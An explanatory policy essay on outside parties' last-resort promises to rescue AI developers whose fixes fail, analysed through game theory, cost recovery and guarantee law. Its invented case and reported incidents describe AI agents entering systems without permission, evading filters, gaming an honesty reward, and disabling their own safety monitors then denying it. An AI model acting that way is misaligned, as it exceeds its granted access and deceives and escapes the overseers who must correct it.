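# Promises by outside parties to step in when an AI developer fails

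## What a last-resort promise is

A last-resort promise is a promise to help or take over only after the party responsible for a problem has tried to fix it and failed. Central banks make such promises to commercial banks that can no longer borrow elsewhere, and national governments make them to regions whose emergency services cannot cope with a flood. The party making the promise does not run the system in trouble and would usually prefer never to act.

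In artificial intelligence, the same arrangement would be between a developer and an outside party, such as a government, a rival company, an insurer, a fund or a body of experts. In 2026, the frontier developers OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) acknowledged that their models had entered real computer systems without authorisation during research or testing, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. If a developer cannot stop such behaviour, somebody else may have to help. Withholding that help until the developer has failed keeps the developer responsible for its product, but it also gives everyone involved a reason to delay.

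### An invented case

Suppose a company called Marlow sells an AI agent that schedules deliveries and pays suppliers for several hundred hospitals and freight firms. In March a customer notices that the agent has used a password from an old file to open a system it had no permission to enter. Marlow's engineers find forty similar actions in the logs and add a filter that blocks them. The actions almost stop, then return in April in forms the filter does not catch. Marlow retrains the model, and the rate falls again for five weeks. In June Marlow removes the agent's access to payments, and the agent starts sending payment requests to other software instead.

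The Standby Office, a publicly funded body, has promised to send thirty engineers and supply a safe replacement system if Marlow's fixes fail. The replacement is a weaker model that can do the most necessary work until Marlow's own model is fit for use.

The events of Marlow's spring are plausible. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had responded by pausing some tests, building a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, and moving high-risk tests into stronger isolation. Those incidents happened during testing, with the models' cybersecurity safeguards deliberately turned off, whereas customers are already using Marlow's agent.

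*Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, a tentative post on the forum LessWrong, offers a precedent for the replacement system too, comparing it to the backup power that hospitals must keep. In the post's example, OpenAI learns that copies of one model are colluding on a cyberattack and sends all cybersecurity work to an older, weaker model until engineers have dealt with the threat. Staff have chosen and tested the switch in advance. In the Marlow case the fallback comes from an outsider rather than from the developer, as in the post, so the outsider needs its own working system and some way to connect it to Marlow's customers.

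### Three roles and five parts

Marlow is the responsible developer, and the Standby Office is the outside party. The protected public is everyone the agent could harm, including the hospitals and freight firms. The promise exists to protect the public, but the public has the weakest position of the three because it seldom sees the logs and takes no part when the other two decide what to do.

The promise itself has five parts. The Standby Office's version leaves some of them open.

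| Part | What it settles | The Standby Office's promise to Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or finding that makes the promise due | A finding that the agent still takes unauthorised actions after Marlow's fixes |
| Exhaustion condition | What the developer must try first | Marlow's "own fixes", with no list and no time limit |
| Decision-maker | Who makes the finding | Open: Marlow, the office or a third body |
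| Help owed | What the outside party must provide | Thirty engineers and a replacement system |
| Payment | Who bears the cost, and when | Open: the office may or may not bill Marlow afterwards |

A promise can have a trigger without an exhaustion condition. For example, the office might agree to step in whenever an agent made ten unauthorised payments in a week, regardless of what Marlow had tried. Anyone with access to the log could then check whether the office had to step in. An exhaustion condition also requires someone to judge what Marlow could still do, and Marlow holds most of the evidence.

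### Conditional and unconditional commitment

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has terms for describing such promises. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) defines a commitment problem as the inability to make credible threats or promises. A promise is credible if its maker will still have reason to carry it out when the time comes. If that reason is missing, a commitment device can supply it by penalizing a broken promise or by removing the option to break it, as when an invading general burns the boats so the army cannot retreat.

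Commitments can be conditional or unconditional. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. If one player is bound to cooperate unconditionally, the other still gains by defecting. But if the first player makes a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other does best by cooperating. Conditional commitments are therefore more powerful, but they are also harder for one party to construct alone, probably because that party must bind itself to more complicated behaviour.

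Commitments also differ in how many parties must agree to them. The Standby Office's commitment would be unilateral if it announced its promise alone, and multilateral if it signed a contract in which Marlow agreed to open its logs and pay part of the bill. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that most conditional commitment devices in society may be multilateral.

The analogy with the Dilemma fails in one respect, because a last-resort promise rewards failure rather than good conduct. The exhaustion condition is meant to correct for this by releasing help only when failure follows a real effort. It works only to the extent that somebody can tell a real effort from a pretended one.

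### What it is easily confused with

The closest thing in AI policy to a last-resort promise is the if-then commitment, in which the developer itself promises to have safeguard Y in place if a model has capability X. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea at length for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024. In Karnofsky's main example, the capability is advising a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do that, its developer may not deploy it until determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and may not even store it until theft is highly unlikely.

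An if-then commitment is meant to prevent harm. It depends on what a model can do rather than on what its developer has failed to repair, and it needs no outside party to step in. Karnofsky concedes that it fits poorly with risks that build up through many smaller incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better. Marlow's forty small trespasses look more like this kind of risk.

The history of if-then commitments is relevant to last-resort promises because both need somebody to admit that a line has been crossed. Anthropic published the first if-then policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when the required safeguards were not ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*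 reports that a board member likened the old approach to tying oneself to the mast. An executive said that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic's second reason was that crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Marlow would have the same incentive not to admit failure if help depended on its doing so, at least where the admission would hurt Marlow more than the help would benefit it. Williams and Freund add that an escape clause had made the old commitments conditional on competitors' behaviour all along, though many readers had taken the pause to be binding.

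A threat to punish is also conditional on failure, and the word "backstop" can refer to either a threat or a rescue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses a framework from one frontier developer, uses the word to mean liability for severe harms. Liability raises the cost of failure for the developer, while a rescue lowers it. A penalty also doesn't repair anything. If a court fines Marlow, the hospitals still have the same agent. An outside party can do both by rescuing first and then charging the developer for the rescue, which is known as cost recovery.

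Unconditional aid has no exhaustion condition. A fire brigade, for example, comes whether or not the householder has tried an extinguisher. If the Standby Office sent engineers to any developer that asked, at any stage, it would be running a public repair service. Developers would not have to prove they had failed first, but Marlow would have less reason to keep a capable repair team of its own.

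Most of the AI arrangements that existed or had been proposed by December 2026 match only part of the full pattern. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, in which developers make promises about their own conduct and no outside party promises to step in. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees, as its chief executive explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These evaluators might make good decision-makers, since they could see whether a fix was working, but their job is to assess, not to repair. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised help to a rival that came close to success, rather than one that was failing. Each of these arrangements can still inform one part of a last-resort promise.

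### The case for and against the condition

The developer usually knows its system best. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model it was training, was writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company threw away three days of training, resumed from an earlier saved version and changed the training tasks. To do the same, outside engineers would have needed the saved version, the training records and enough familiarity with the model to recognise the notes as a warning. In the Marlow case, thirty newcomers in March might well have slowed down the people writing the filter.

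Help that comes first can also weaken the developer's own effort. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. If Marlow's board knows that public engineers will arrive at the first sign of trouble, it has less reason to pay for its own engineers or to hold back a product that is not ready.

But a developer can know its system better than anyone else and still not understand it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work. One had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat application and took these as permission to switch off alerts to the security team. The other removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied it. The company said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI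 agents disabled their own safety monitors*. The episode weakens the assumption that more time alone with the problem will lead the developer to the cause, though it does not show that outsiders would have done better.

The main argument against the condition is that the developer can always try another remedy. A 2025 plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a sensible engineering loop in which the developer audits the model during training, looks for the cause if signs of misalignment appear, rewinds the training as far as necessary, and tries again using what it learned. Since each failed attempt leads to another, failure alone cannot show that the developer has run out of options.

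Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests how long a developer can keep finding remedies to try. In April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the environments for problems. The classifiers and stronger isolation followed in the summer. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in October, after a wider search had turned up more unintended actions, the company restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations and began removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions. At least one of those actions, a false tip to a police website, dates from July, so the October findings do not prove that the August repairs had failed. But a capable company was still finding reasonable things to try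 after eight months, and a strict reading of "exhausted" would have kept any rescuer waiting throughout.

These arguments get stronger or weaker as a case goes on. In March, Marlow's superior knowledge is a good reason not to step in. By June, three fixes have failed, and each failure is some evidence that this knowledge is not enough, even though a fourth fix is available. An exhaustion condition that treats March and June alike will give the wrong answer in one of those months.

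### Too early, too late or never

The Standby Office would step in too early if it acted in March, while Marlow could still fix the agent alone. Hospitals would move to a weaker system unnecessarily, and Marlow would learn that it could rely on the office next time.

If the engineers arrive in September, after the agent has emptied a supplier's account or halted a delivery of medicines, they can prevent a repeat but are too late to undo the loss. OpenAI's July 2026 breach shows how little time there may be. About 700 of its agents took part in the security test that led to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 8 to 13 July. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have prompted an earlier response. An outside party that had to wait for OpenAI's own response to fail would have started even later.

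Help may also never come. Marlow may keep finding one more fix to try while nobody has the authority to say that it has failed, so the promise never falls due. Or the promise may fall due and the Standby Office may not act, because its engineers are busy elsewhere or the cost now looks too high. The two cases look the same to a hospital with a misbehaving agent. The first case calls for a clearer condition or a deadline, and the second calls for a promise that the office would face serious consequences for breaking.

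## Why the promise and its condition are hard to believe together

The Standby Office needs the hospitals and freight firms to believe that it will step in if Marlow's fixes fail, but it needs Marlow to believe that it will stay away unless Marlow has made a serious effort. The two claims are hard to believe together because the office's only reason to step in is the damage a misbehaving agent does, and that damage is the same whether or not its maker tried to fix the agent.

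### Plans that lose their appeal

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best plan to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. The classic account is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), and the background paper for the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics presents this problem as the article's key insight. The article gives the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. Once houses are there, though, the government would rather pay for dams and levees than let the houses flood. People would stay away if they believed the government would never build the dams, but they can work out that it will once enough others have built houses. So unless a law forbids building there, the houses go up and the army's engineers build the dams.

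The government in this example chooses sensibly and looks ahead. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later policymakers will choose in the same way. A government that follows such a policy considers the whole future, but it leaves out how expecting a policy changes what people do beforehand. In the article's two-period case, the condition for the best plan therefore contains an extra term, which is how much the second period's policy changes behaviour in the first, multiplied by how much that behaviour matters to society. The consistent policy is as good as the best plan only if one of these two factors is zero.

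With a last-resort promise, the second period's policy is the rescue and the first period's behaviour is the developer's effort. If expecting a rescue reduces effort, and less effort leads to more failures, then both parts of the extra term are nonzero.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom to choose. He was writing about bargaining and deterrence between opponents. The flood plain example shows that a well-meaning government may also need to restrict its own future choices, even when everyone agrees on the goal.

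### A game worked backwards

A small game with invented numbers, in millions of dollars, makes the problem precise. If a failure stays unresolved, the public loses 100 and the developer loses 30. A serious effort costs the developer 10 and raises its chance of fixing the failure from 0.4 to 0.9. The outside party can spend 30 to end the harm to both. It is a public body, so it counts the public's losses as its own. The outside party announces its promise, the developer chooses whether to make the effort, the fix works or fails, and then the outside party decides whether to help.

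If no outside party will step in, a developer that makes the effort pays 10 and has a 0.1 chance of losing 30, for an expected cost of 13. A developer that doesn't make the effort has a 0.6 chance of losing 30, for an expected cost of 18, so the developer makes the effort out of self-interest.

Now suppose the outside party offers a free rescue. After a failed fix, it loses 30 if it helps and 100 if it stays away, so it helps. The developer can foresee this. Because the rescue removes its loss from failure whether or not it makes the effort, it now loses 10 if it makes the effort and nothing if it doesn't. It therefore makes no effort, and the chance of failure rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

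The outside party may have announced that it would help only a developer that had tried. But when it faces a developer that did not try, it still compares the cost of helping, 30, with the public loss of 100, and so has reason to help. If the public loss were below 30, it would have no reason to help anyone. No level of loss gives it a reason to help the developer that tried and refuse the one that did not, so any loss large enough to make the promise of help believable also makes the condition unbelievable.

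| Arrangement | Developer's choice | Expected cost to developer | Expected cost to public and outside party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue | Effort | 13 | 10 | 23 |
| Free rescue whatever the developer did | No effort | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Free rescue only after effort, if the developer believes it | Effort | 10 | 3 | 13 |

A firm policy of never helping has an expected cost to the public body of 10, compared with 18 for a free rescue, but the public body would regret that policy every time a fix failed. When the developer's costs are included, the free rescue is better than never helping, because a rescue costing 30 prevents a combined loss of 130. The free rescue is therefore not the worst arrangement in this game, though it wastes 5 compared with the best one and moves the whole bill from the developer to the public.

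The result depends on a rescue costing the same whether or not the developer prepared for it. Suppose instead that it cost 30 after a serious effort, which had left good logs and a tested connection to the replacement system, but 120 when the developer had prepared nothing. The outside party would then refuse to rescue the unprepared developer even without a commitment device. Real rescues probably do cost more when the developer has neglected its records, but the difference would have to be very large to outweigh a serious public loss.

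### Samaritans and soft budgets

The economist James Buchanan described a similar trap for charity in a 1975 essay, since reprinted as *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2025). According to an article in ProMarket, economists use the name for cases in which a benevolent person or institution gives money to people in need who do not use it to improve their situation. The article also stresses what Buchanan called strategic courage, roughly the willingness to refuse help now so that people take more care later. In the game, refusing leaves the outside party 70 worse off each time, the difference between 100 and 30. This loss grows with the harm, so refusal is hardest for those who care most about the victims.

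Refusing to help also leaves some of the people who took no precautions in bad shape, as the economics site Econlib points out. An AI rescue is even harder to refuse because most of the people harmed would be bystanders. If the Standby Office stays away, Marlow loses 30 and everyone else loses 100. A charity can at least justify turning away a careless applicant on the grounds that the applicant had a choice, but the bystanders did not have one.

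The problem can arise even without benevolence. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), the Hungarian economist János Kornai describes an organisation's budget constraint as soft when another institution, typically the state, will pay for its excess spending. The more likely the organisation thinks help is, the softer the constraint. Marlow's private estimate of that likelihood therefore matters, rather than the office's announcement.

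In the game, the developer's effort is sensitive to that guess. If the developer expects a free rescue with probability *s*, its expected cost is 10 + 3(1 − *s*) with the effort and 18(1 − *s*) without it. The effort is worthwhile only if *s* is below one third, so an outside party that refused half of all careless developers would still rescue too many. It could also undo a refusal with other financial help, since Kornai counts subsidies, tax exemptions and cheap credit among the things that soften a budget.

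Lenders can have purely commercial reasons to keep financing a project they know is poor. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) models creditors who continue to fund such projects because they have already sunk money into them. Suppose a bank has put 10 into a project that will return 8 if it receives another 5, and nothing otherwise. The bank would not have agreed at the start to spend 15 to get 8, but it will now spend 5 to get 8. An entrepreneur who expects this has less reason to avoid bad projects.

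How strongly rescued banks, energy suppliers and polluters respond to such incentives is an empirical question that can't be settled with the game's numbers. But in the game, a developer that is neither lazy nor dishonest can stop trying simply because it foresees what the outside party will want to do later.

### Charging for the rescue

Cost recovery can avoid the problem because it does not require the outside party to refuse anyone. The outside party helps every developer whose fix fails and charges each of them an amount *r*. A developer expects to pay 10 + 0.1*r* if it makes the effort and 0.6*r* if it does not. Making the effort is cheaper when 0.5*r* is more than 10, so *r* must exceed 20. In general, the charge must exceed the cost of the effort divided by the improvement in the chance of a fix.

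A developer that makes no effort needs rescuing six times as often as one that does, so on average it pays six times as much in charges, without anyone having to judge how hard it tried.

The charge also has an upper limit if the developer can hide its failure. The developer loses 30 from an unresolved failure, so it will ask for help only if the charge is below 30. If the charge is above 30, the developer still makes the effort but hides any failure that remains, and the public's expected loss returns to 10. Anthropic's old commitment to pause created a similar incentive to keep quiet.

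The charge must therefore be between 20 and 30. At 25, the developer expects to pay 12.5 if it makes the effort and 15 if it doesn't, so it makes the effort. In one case out of ten it still fails and asks for help, and the outside party spends 30 and gets 25 back. The total expected cost is 13, the same as if everyone believed the condition.

Full cost recovery, at 30, would sit exactly at the top of the window, but only by coincidence, because the upper limit comes from the developer's own loss, not the cost of the rescue. If a rescue cost 50, the charge would still have to stay below 30, and the public would have to pay more than 20 each time. Requiring developers to repay the full cost can lead them to report nothing.

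Limited assets lower the ceiling on the charge. If the developer's owners can lose at most 25, a hidden failure costs them 25 rather than 30, and the window shrinks to between 20 and 25. If they can lose only 15, the window closes, because the developer expects to lose 11.5 with the effort and 9 without it, whether the loss comes from the charge or from the failure itself. It would therefore make no effort even if nobody had promised to rescue it.

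Better detection widens the window only if concealment carries a penalty on top of the ordinary charge. Suppose outsiders discover half of all concealed failures in time to step in, and then collect only the ordinary charge. The developer still hides a failure at any charge above 30, because it pays no more if outsiders find the failure than if it reports the failure itself. If concealment adds a penalty of 20, the highest charge at which the developer will report rises from 30 to 50. With the same penalty but only one in five concealed failures discovered, that limit is 35.

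The outside party could also try to observe effort and charge only developers that had not tried. With a perfect judge, any charge above about 16.7 would restore effort, and developers that tried would pay nothing. If the judge wrongly blames one in five developers that tried and wrongly clears one in five that did not, the minimum rises to about 21.7, which is higher than the 20 needed when everyone pays. The two minimums are equal when the error rate is one in seven. Above that rate, a flat charge gives a better incentive than a charge that depends on the judge's verdict, but developers that did everything they could also have to pay it.

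If the public would lose 1,000 instead of 100, neither limit changes, but charging too much becomes a worse mistake than charging too little. At a charge of 19, which is slightly too low, the developer makes no effort, and rescues cost the outside party an average of 6.6, net of the charges it collects. At a charge of 31, which is slightly too high, the developer hides its failures, and the public loses an average of 100. An outside party that is unsure of the developer's private loss should therefore aim nearer to 20 than to 30. This assumes that a rescue can still end the harm. If rescues often fail, prevention matters more, and a charge that barely restores effort may not be enough.

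The charge has a time-inconsistency problem of its own. After the rescue, the office may prefer to forgive the bill because collecting it would bankrupt a company that hospitals rely on. Or it may be tempted to demand more than it announced, since Marlow has already admitted the failure and cannot take the admission back. Kydland and Prescott describe a similar problem in the oil industry of the 1970s. Supporters of a tax on "excessive" oil profits argued correctly that it could not change past investments, but companies that expected such measures would invest less in new sources of oil. Likewise, a developer that expects an open-ended bill will keep quiet about its failure. The outside party therefore has to commit to a figure and neither forgive it nor raise it later.

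### Commitment devices compared

The half of the promise that needs support depends on who makes it. A public body that counts the public's loss of 100 as its own will want to help, so it needs a device that makes it refuse or collect the charge. An insurer or rival developer may bear none of that loss, in which case the 30 is simply a cost and it needs a device that makes it step in.

| Device | Effect on the help | Effect on the condition or charge |
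|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Useful if the outside party expects many more cases | Weak when the public loss is large |
| Deposit | Secures money but not skilled people | Secures the charge in advance |
| Contract that customers can enforce | Strong on paper, slow in court | None |
| Delegation with narrow instructions | Depends on the instructions | Strong until somebody overrules the agent |
| Law | Strong if it creates a duty and funds it | Better for a fixed charge than for refusal |

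**Reputation.** Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as a valuable asset that a party can pledge as collateral for good behaviour. The game gives a rough idea of how much that reputation would have to be worth. Refusing a developer that did not try costs the public body 70. If the refusal convinces later developers that the condition is real, each later case costs the body 3 instead of 18, so it recovers the 70 after five cases. If the public loss is 1,000, the refusal costs 970 and takes sixty-five cases to recover. Few officials would let a disaster continue for a benefit that takes so many cases to arrive. Outsiders may also mistake a justified refusal for a broken promise.

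Marlow could deposit 25 before it sells the agent. The office would receive the money if it had to step in, and Marlow would get it back after a period without a rescue. The money would be there even if Marlow later went bankrupt, and the office could not quietly waive the bill. An insurer or rival could also post a deposit and lose it if it failed to help. But a developer that gets its deposit back when nobody knows of a failure still has a reason to hide one, so the ceiling on the charge remains.

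Software can take over holding the money and paying it out. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents such a system for AI agents that hire one another. In its main example, a family deposits 300 euros and a travel agency's agent arranges a trip. A program releases the money once the agent proves that it has booked three nights and obtained a visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or thirty days pass, the family gets a refund. Neither side can block a payment that is due. If no formula can settle a question, the parties accept as true the verdict of an expert procedure they chose when they signed, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt.

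A rescue deposit could work in much the same way, but it is harder to judge whether Marlow has made a serious effort than whether a visa exists. Fixing the procedure in advance stops the parties from later choosing one that would give the verdict they want, but it doesn't make the verdict more accurate. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot repair a badly written agreement.

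**Contracts enforceable by a beneficiary.** The hospitals could have a right to the office's help that they could enforce in court. This suits an outside party that might prefer not to step in, such as an insurer. It doesn't help enforce the condition, because the hospitals want help whatever Marlow did. Marlow and the office could write the condition into their own contract, but after a failure both would gain by ignoring it. A rival developer that had paid for its own repairs would have a reason to object, and the contract could give it standing to do so, though it might also want Marlow to fail. Litigation is also slow, and a hospital that wins damages a year later has spent that year without a working system.

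**Delegation.** The outside party can hand the decision to somebody who does not feel the loss of 100. That person might have instructions to help only after certain findings and to charge exactly 25. *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025) discusses Buchanan's similar recommendation of institutions that avoid personal involvement in welfare programmes. There is some historical evidence that this can help. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma*, a study of an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s, concludes that private organisations can reduce the problem by adopting rules for themselves. However, turning somebody away did not usually put thousands of strangers at risk, so the pressure to make an exception was probably weaker than it would be with Marlow.

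Splitting the money among several funders also makes refusal easier to believe. Dewatripont and Maskin find that decentralised credit lets lenders commit to not refinancing poor projects, which discourages entrepreneurs from starting them. For AI, this would mean several funds that all had to agree before anyone paid for a rescue. But the funds could also fail to agree when the developer had done everything right.

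Delegation lasts only as long as the person who delegated doesn't interfere. If hospitals are losing their deliveries and the office's director refuses to act because Marlow skipped a required step, the responsible minister will be asked to intervene. The minister then faces the original choice between 30 and 100, and can usually replace the director. Narrow instructions are also poorly suited to unforeseen failures, and a director with no stake in the outcome may follow them even when they make no sense.

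Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make those rules slow to change. For example, they suggest that Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. Patents show that governments can keep to such rules. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, yet few people would think it reasonable to withdraw the patent then.

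The proposal for slow procedures makes an exception for emergencies, however, and a last-resort promise falls due only in something close to an emergency. A statute that forbids the Standby Office to help careless developers will be under most pressure on the day it first applies. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts a rule that prescribes the same action in all circumstances, such as never providing flood relief, with a rule that prescribes different responses to different circumstances. An exhaustion condition is the second kind of rule, and someone can dispute every circumstance it mentions. A fixed charge is simpler because it lets the rescue go ahead and requires only a finding that the rescue took place.

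The law can also regulate the developer directly. In the flood-plain example, a ban on building can work even if people expect the government to provide dams. A legal duty to maintain a repair team, keep usable logs and report failures would make the office less dependent on threats it doesn't want to carry out. Enforcing that duty would require inspectors, who would find it easier to detect a missing repair team than one that makes little effort.

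A national law applies only to the outside parties under that government. If Marlow can get a free rescue from another country, a charge of 25 at home will not restore its effort. Governments could each agree to adopt the same charge if enough others did. Dafoe and colleagues describe a similar compact among American states, in which each promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same promise.

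## When a developer's own remedies count as exhausted, and who decides

With a fixed charge, the Standby Office can help Marlow without first judging how hard Marlow tried, but it still has to know when Marlow has exhausted its own remedies. Lawyers have long dealt with this question, because many legal duties fall on a second party only after someone has turned to the first. In some areas of law, an injured person has to go all the way to a country's highest court before anyone else will step in, while in others a bank has to pay within days and the parties dispute the payment afterwards.

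### Guarantees of collection and of payment

Suppose a bakery borrows $50,000 from a bank and the owner's aunt guarantees the loan. If the bakery stops paying, the kind of guarantee the aunt signed determines what the bank can demand from her.

Under a guarantee of collection, the bank has to go after the bakery first. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states enact with small variations, covers such guarantees on promissory notes and similar instruments. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 3-419* requires the aunt to pay only if one of four things is true: an attempt to enforce a court judgment against the bakery has failed to recover the debt, the bakery is insolvent, nobody can serve it with legal papers, or it is otherwise apparent that the bank cannot get the money from it. The bank therefore need not sue a bankrupt bakery or chase an owner who has vanished,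 even if the aunt clearly insisted on going last.

If an aunt guarantees payment of a bakery's bank loan, the bank can demand the money from her as soon as the debt is due, without pursuing the bakery first. The District of Columbia's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, in Justia's *§ 28:3-419. Instruments signed for accommodation* (2018), makes this the default. A guarantor who wants the bank to pursue the borrower first has to say so unambiguously. Either way, if the aunt pays, she can recover the money from the bakery, and she takes over the bank's rights to any collateral.

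The Standby Office has promised to help if Marlow's "own fixes" fail. If courts treated that wording as American law treats a vague guarantee, the office would have to help without waiting for those fixes to fail, because it never clearly reserved the right to wait.

Civil-law countries such as France start from the opposite default. There the aunt can make the bank sue the bakery first, a right called the benefit of discussion (French Business Law, *Article 2305 of the French Civil Code*). She must invoke it as soon as the bank takes proceedings against her, and she must point out assets of the bakery that the bank can seize. These can't include assets whose ownership is in dispute or that are already pledged to somebody else (French Business Law, *Article 2305-1 of the French Civil Code*). The Civil Code of Québec (National Assembly of Québec) also requires her to advance the cost of pursuing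 the assets. If the bank then neglects to act and the bakery becomes insolvent, the bank bears the loss up to the value of the assets she named.

This rule would transfer well to AI. If the Standby Office wanted to wait, it would have to name a particular fix, show that Marlow had the means to carry it out, and pay for the attempt. Under the present promise, waiting costs the office no money. Saying that Marlow could probably still do something would not be enough, and a speculative research idea would not count, just as a disputed asset does not.

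Creditors who can choose their terms seldom agree to wait. Under French law, guarantors cannot make the creditor pursue the debtor first if they have waived that right or bound themselves jointly with the debtor, and most guarantors in France now do one or the other. In Louisiana, Justia's *Art. 5152. Surety's right to plead* (2011) allows this defence only where the contract with the creditor created it. Banks can insist on not waiting because they can refuse the loan. Hospitals and freight firms would have less bargaining power with a public body that offers its help unasked, so they may have to accept the exhaustion condition.

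Legal systems also differ in how severely they treat a creditor who neglects to pursue the debtor. In California, a guarantor can require the creditor to do so, and if the creditor doesn't, FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* releases the guarantor only to the extent that the neglect has harmed it. If a hospital delayed sending Marlow its logs and this added a tenth to the cost of the rescue, a similar rule would subtract the added cost from what the office owed the hospital and leave the rest of the promise in force.

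### Payment on demand

Under a demand guarantee, no one has to decide whether remedies have been exhausted. Suppose a government hires a foreign company to build a water plant and wants security in case the company fails. The company's bank promises to pay up to a fixed sum when the government presents a demand in the agreed form. Many such guarantees follow the International Chamber of Commerce's *Uniform Rules for Demand Guarantees* (2010).

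Under these rules, the government has to state how the company has broken its obligations, but it does not have to prove it. The bank checks only whether the papers appear in order on their face, and it has five business days to do so. If it rejects the demand, it must send a single notice listing every defect within those five days. If it misses the deadline, it can no longer argue that the demand was defective. It also cannot rely on the company's defences. The company has to reimburse the bank and can then sue the government if the demand was unjustified.

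Under one article of the rules, if a guarantee contains a condition but does not specify a document that would show its fulfilment, the bank disregards the condition, apart from dates and matters it can check in its own records or in an index that the guarantee names. An exhaustion condition therefore has to call for a document that someone is able to sign. A clause saying "only after the company has tried all reasonable repairs" would have no effect, but one requiring an independent engineer's certificate that two repairs had failed would work.

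The obvious danger is a false demand. The rules protect a bank that pays in good faith on an untrue statement, although courts in many countries will stop payment where fraud is clear. Businesses accept this risk because a court can later order the money returned. An AI rescue is only partly reversible. If a hospital calls for help without good reason, the Standby Office can send its engineers home and bill the hospital. But if several hundred customers have already moved to a weaker model, nobody can undo the deliveries that model mishandled or the contracts Marlow lost. Acting on demand therefore works better for promises of money or engineers' time than for promises to take over the service.

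### When a builder fails

A construction bond comes closer to the Marlow case, because the outside party may have to finish the work rather than pay for it. The owner of a building project often requires the builder to obtain a performance bond from a surety, usually an insurance company, which promises that the work will be done if the builder defaults. The best-known American form is the American Institute of Architects' *Document A312* (2010). Provided that the owner is not itself in default, for example by failing to pay the builder, the surety has to act after these steps:

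1. The owner notifies the builder and the surety that it is considering declaring a default.
2. The owner can call a conference of all three. If it does not, the surety has five business days to ask for one. They must meet within ten business days of the surety's receiving the notice, unless the owner agrees to a later date.
3. If all three agree, the builder gets a reasonable time to perform. The owner can still declare a default later.
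4. The owner declares the default, terminates the building contract and notifies the surety.
5. The owner agrees to pay the rest of the contract price to the surety or to a new builder.

None of these steps requires anyone to decide whether the builder has tried everything. The bond defines a default as a failure to meet a material term of the contract that the builder has not remedied and the owner has not waived. The builder gets a warning, possibly a meeting, and as much extra time as the owner and the surety will allow. The fourth step, dismissing the builder, helps ensure that the owner is acting in good faith, since an owner that only wants to put pressure on its builder will hesitate to take it.

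Hospitals could not safely take that step. If they had to cancel Marlow's service before the Standby Office owed them anything, they would have no delivery system while the office prepared its own. A rescue agreement could instead require them to commit to leaving Marlow but delay the termination until the office's system was running.

Once the steps are complete, the surety has several options. With the owner's consent, it can arrange for the original builder to finish. It can complete the work itself, through its own agents or contractors. It can obtain bids from other builders and pay the owner's extra costs. Or it can investigate and either pay what it owes or deny liability with reasons. The amount of the bond caps its liability unless it takes on the work itself, which probably makes that option less attractive. For the Standby Office, the first option would mean sending its thirty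 engineers to work under Marlow's direction. This would remain possible even if Marlow had failed working alone.

A surety that does none of these things with reasonable promptness receives a second notice and is in default seven days later. Those seven days are a cure period, a fixed time in which a party may put things right before others act. Some AI bills give developers a cure period, whereas here it limits how long the surety can delay.

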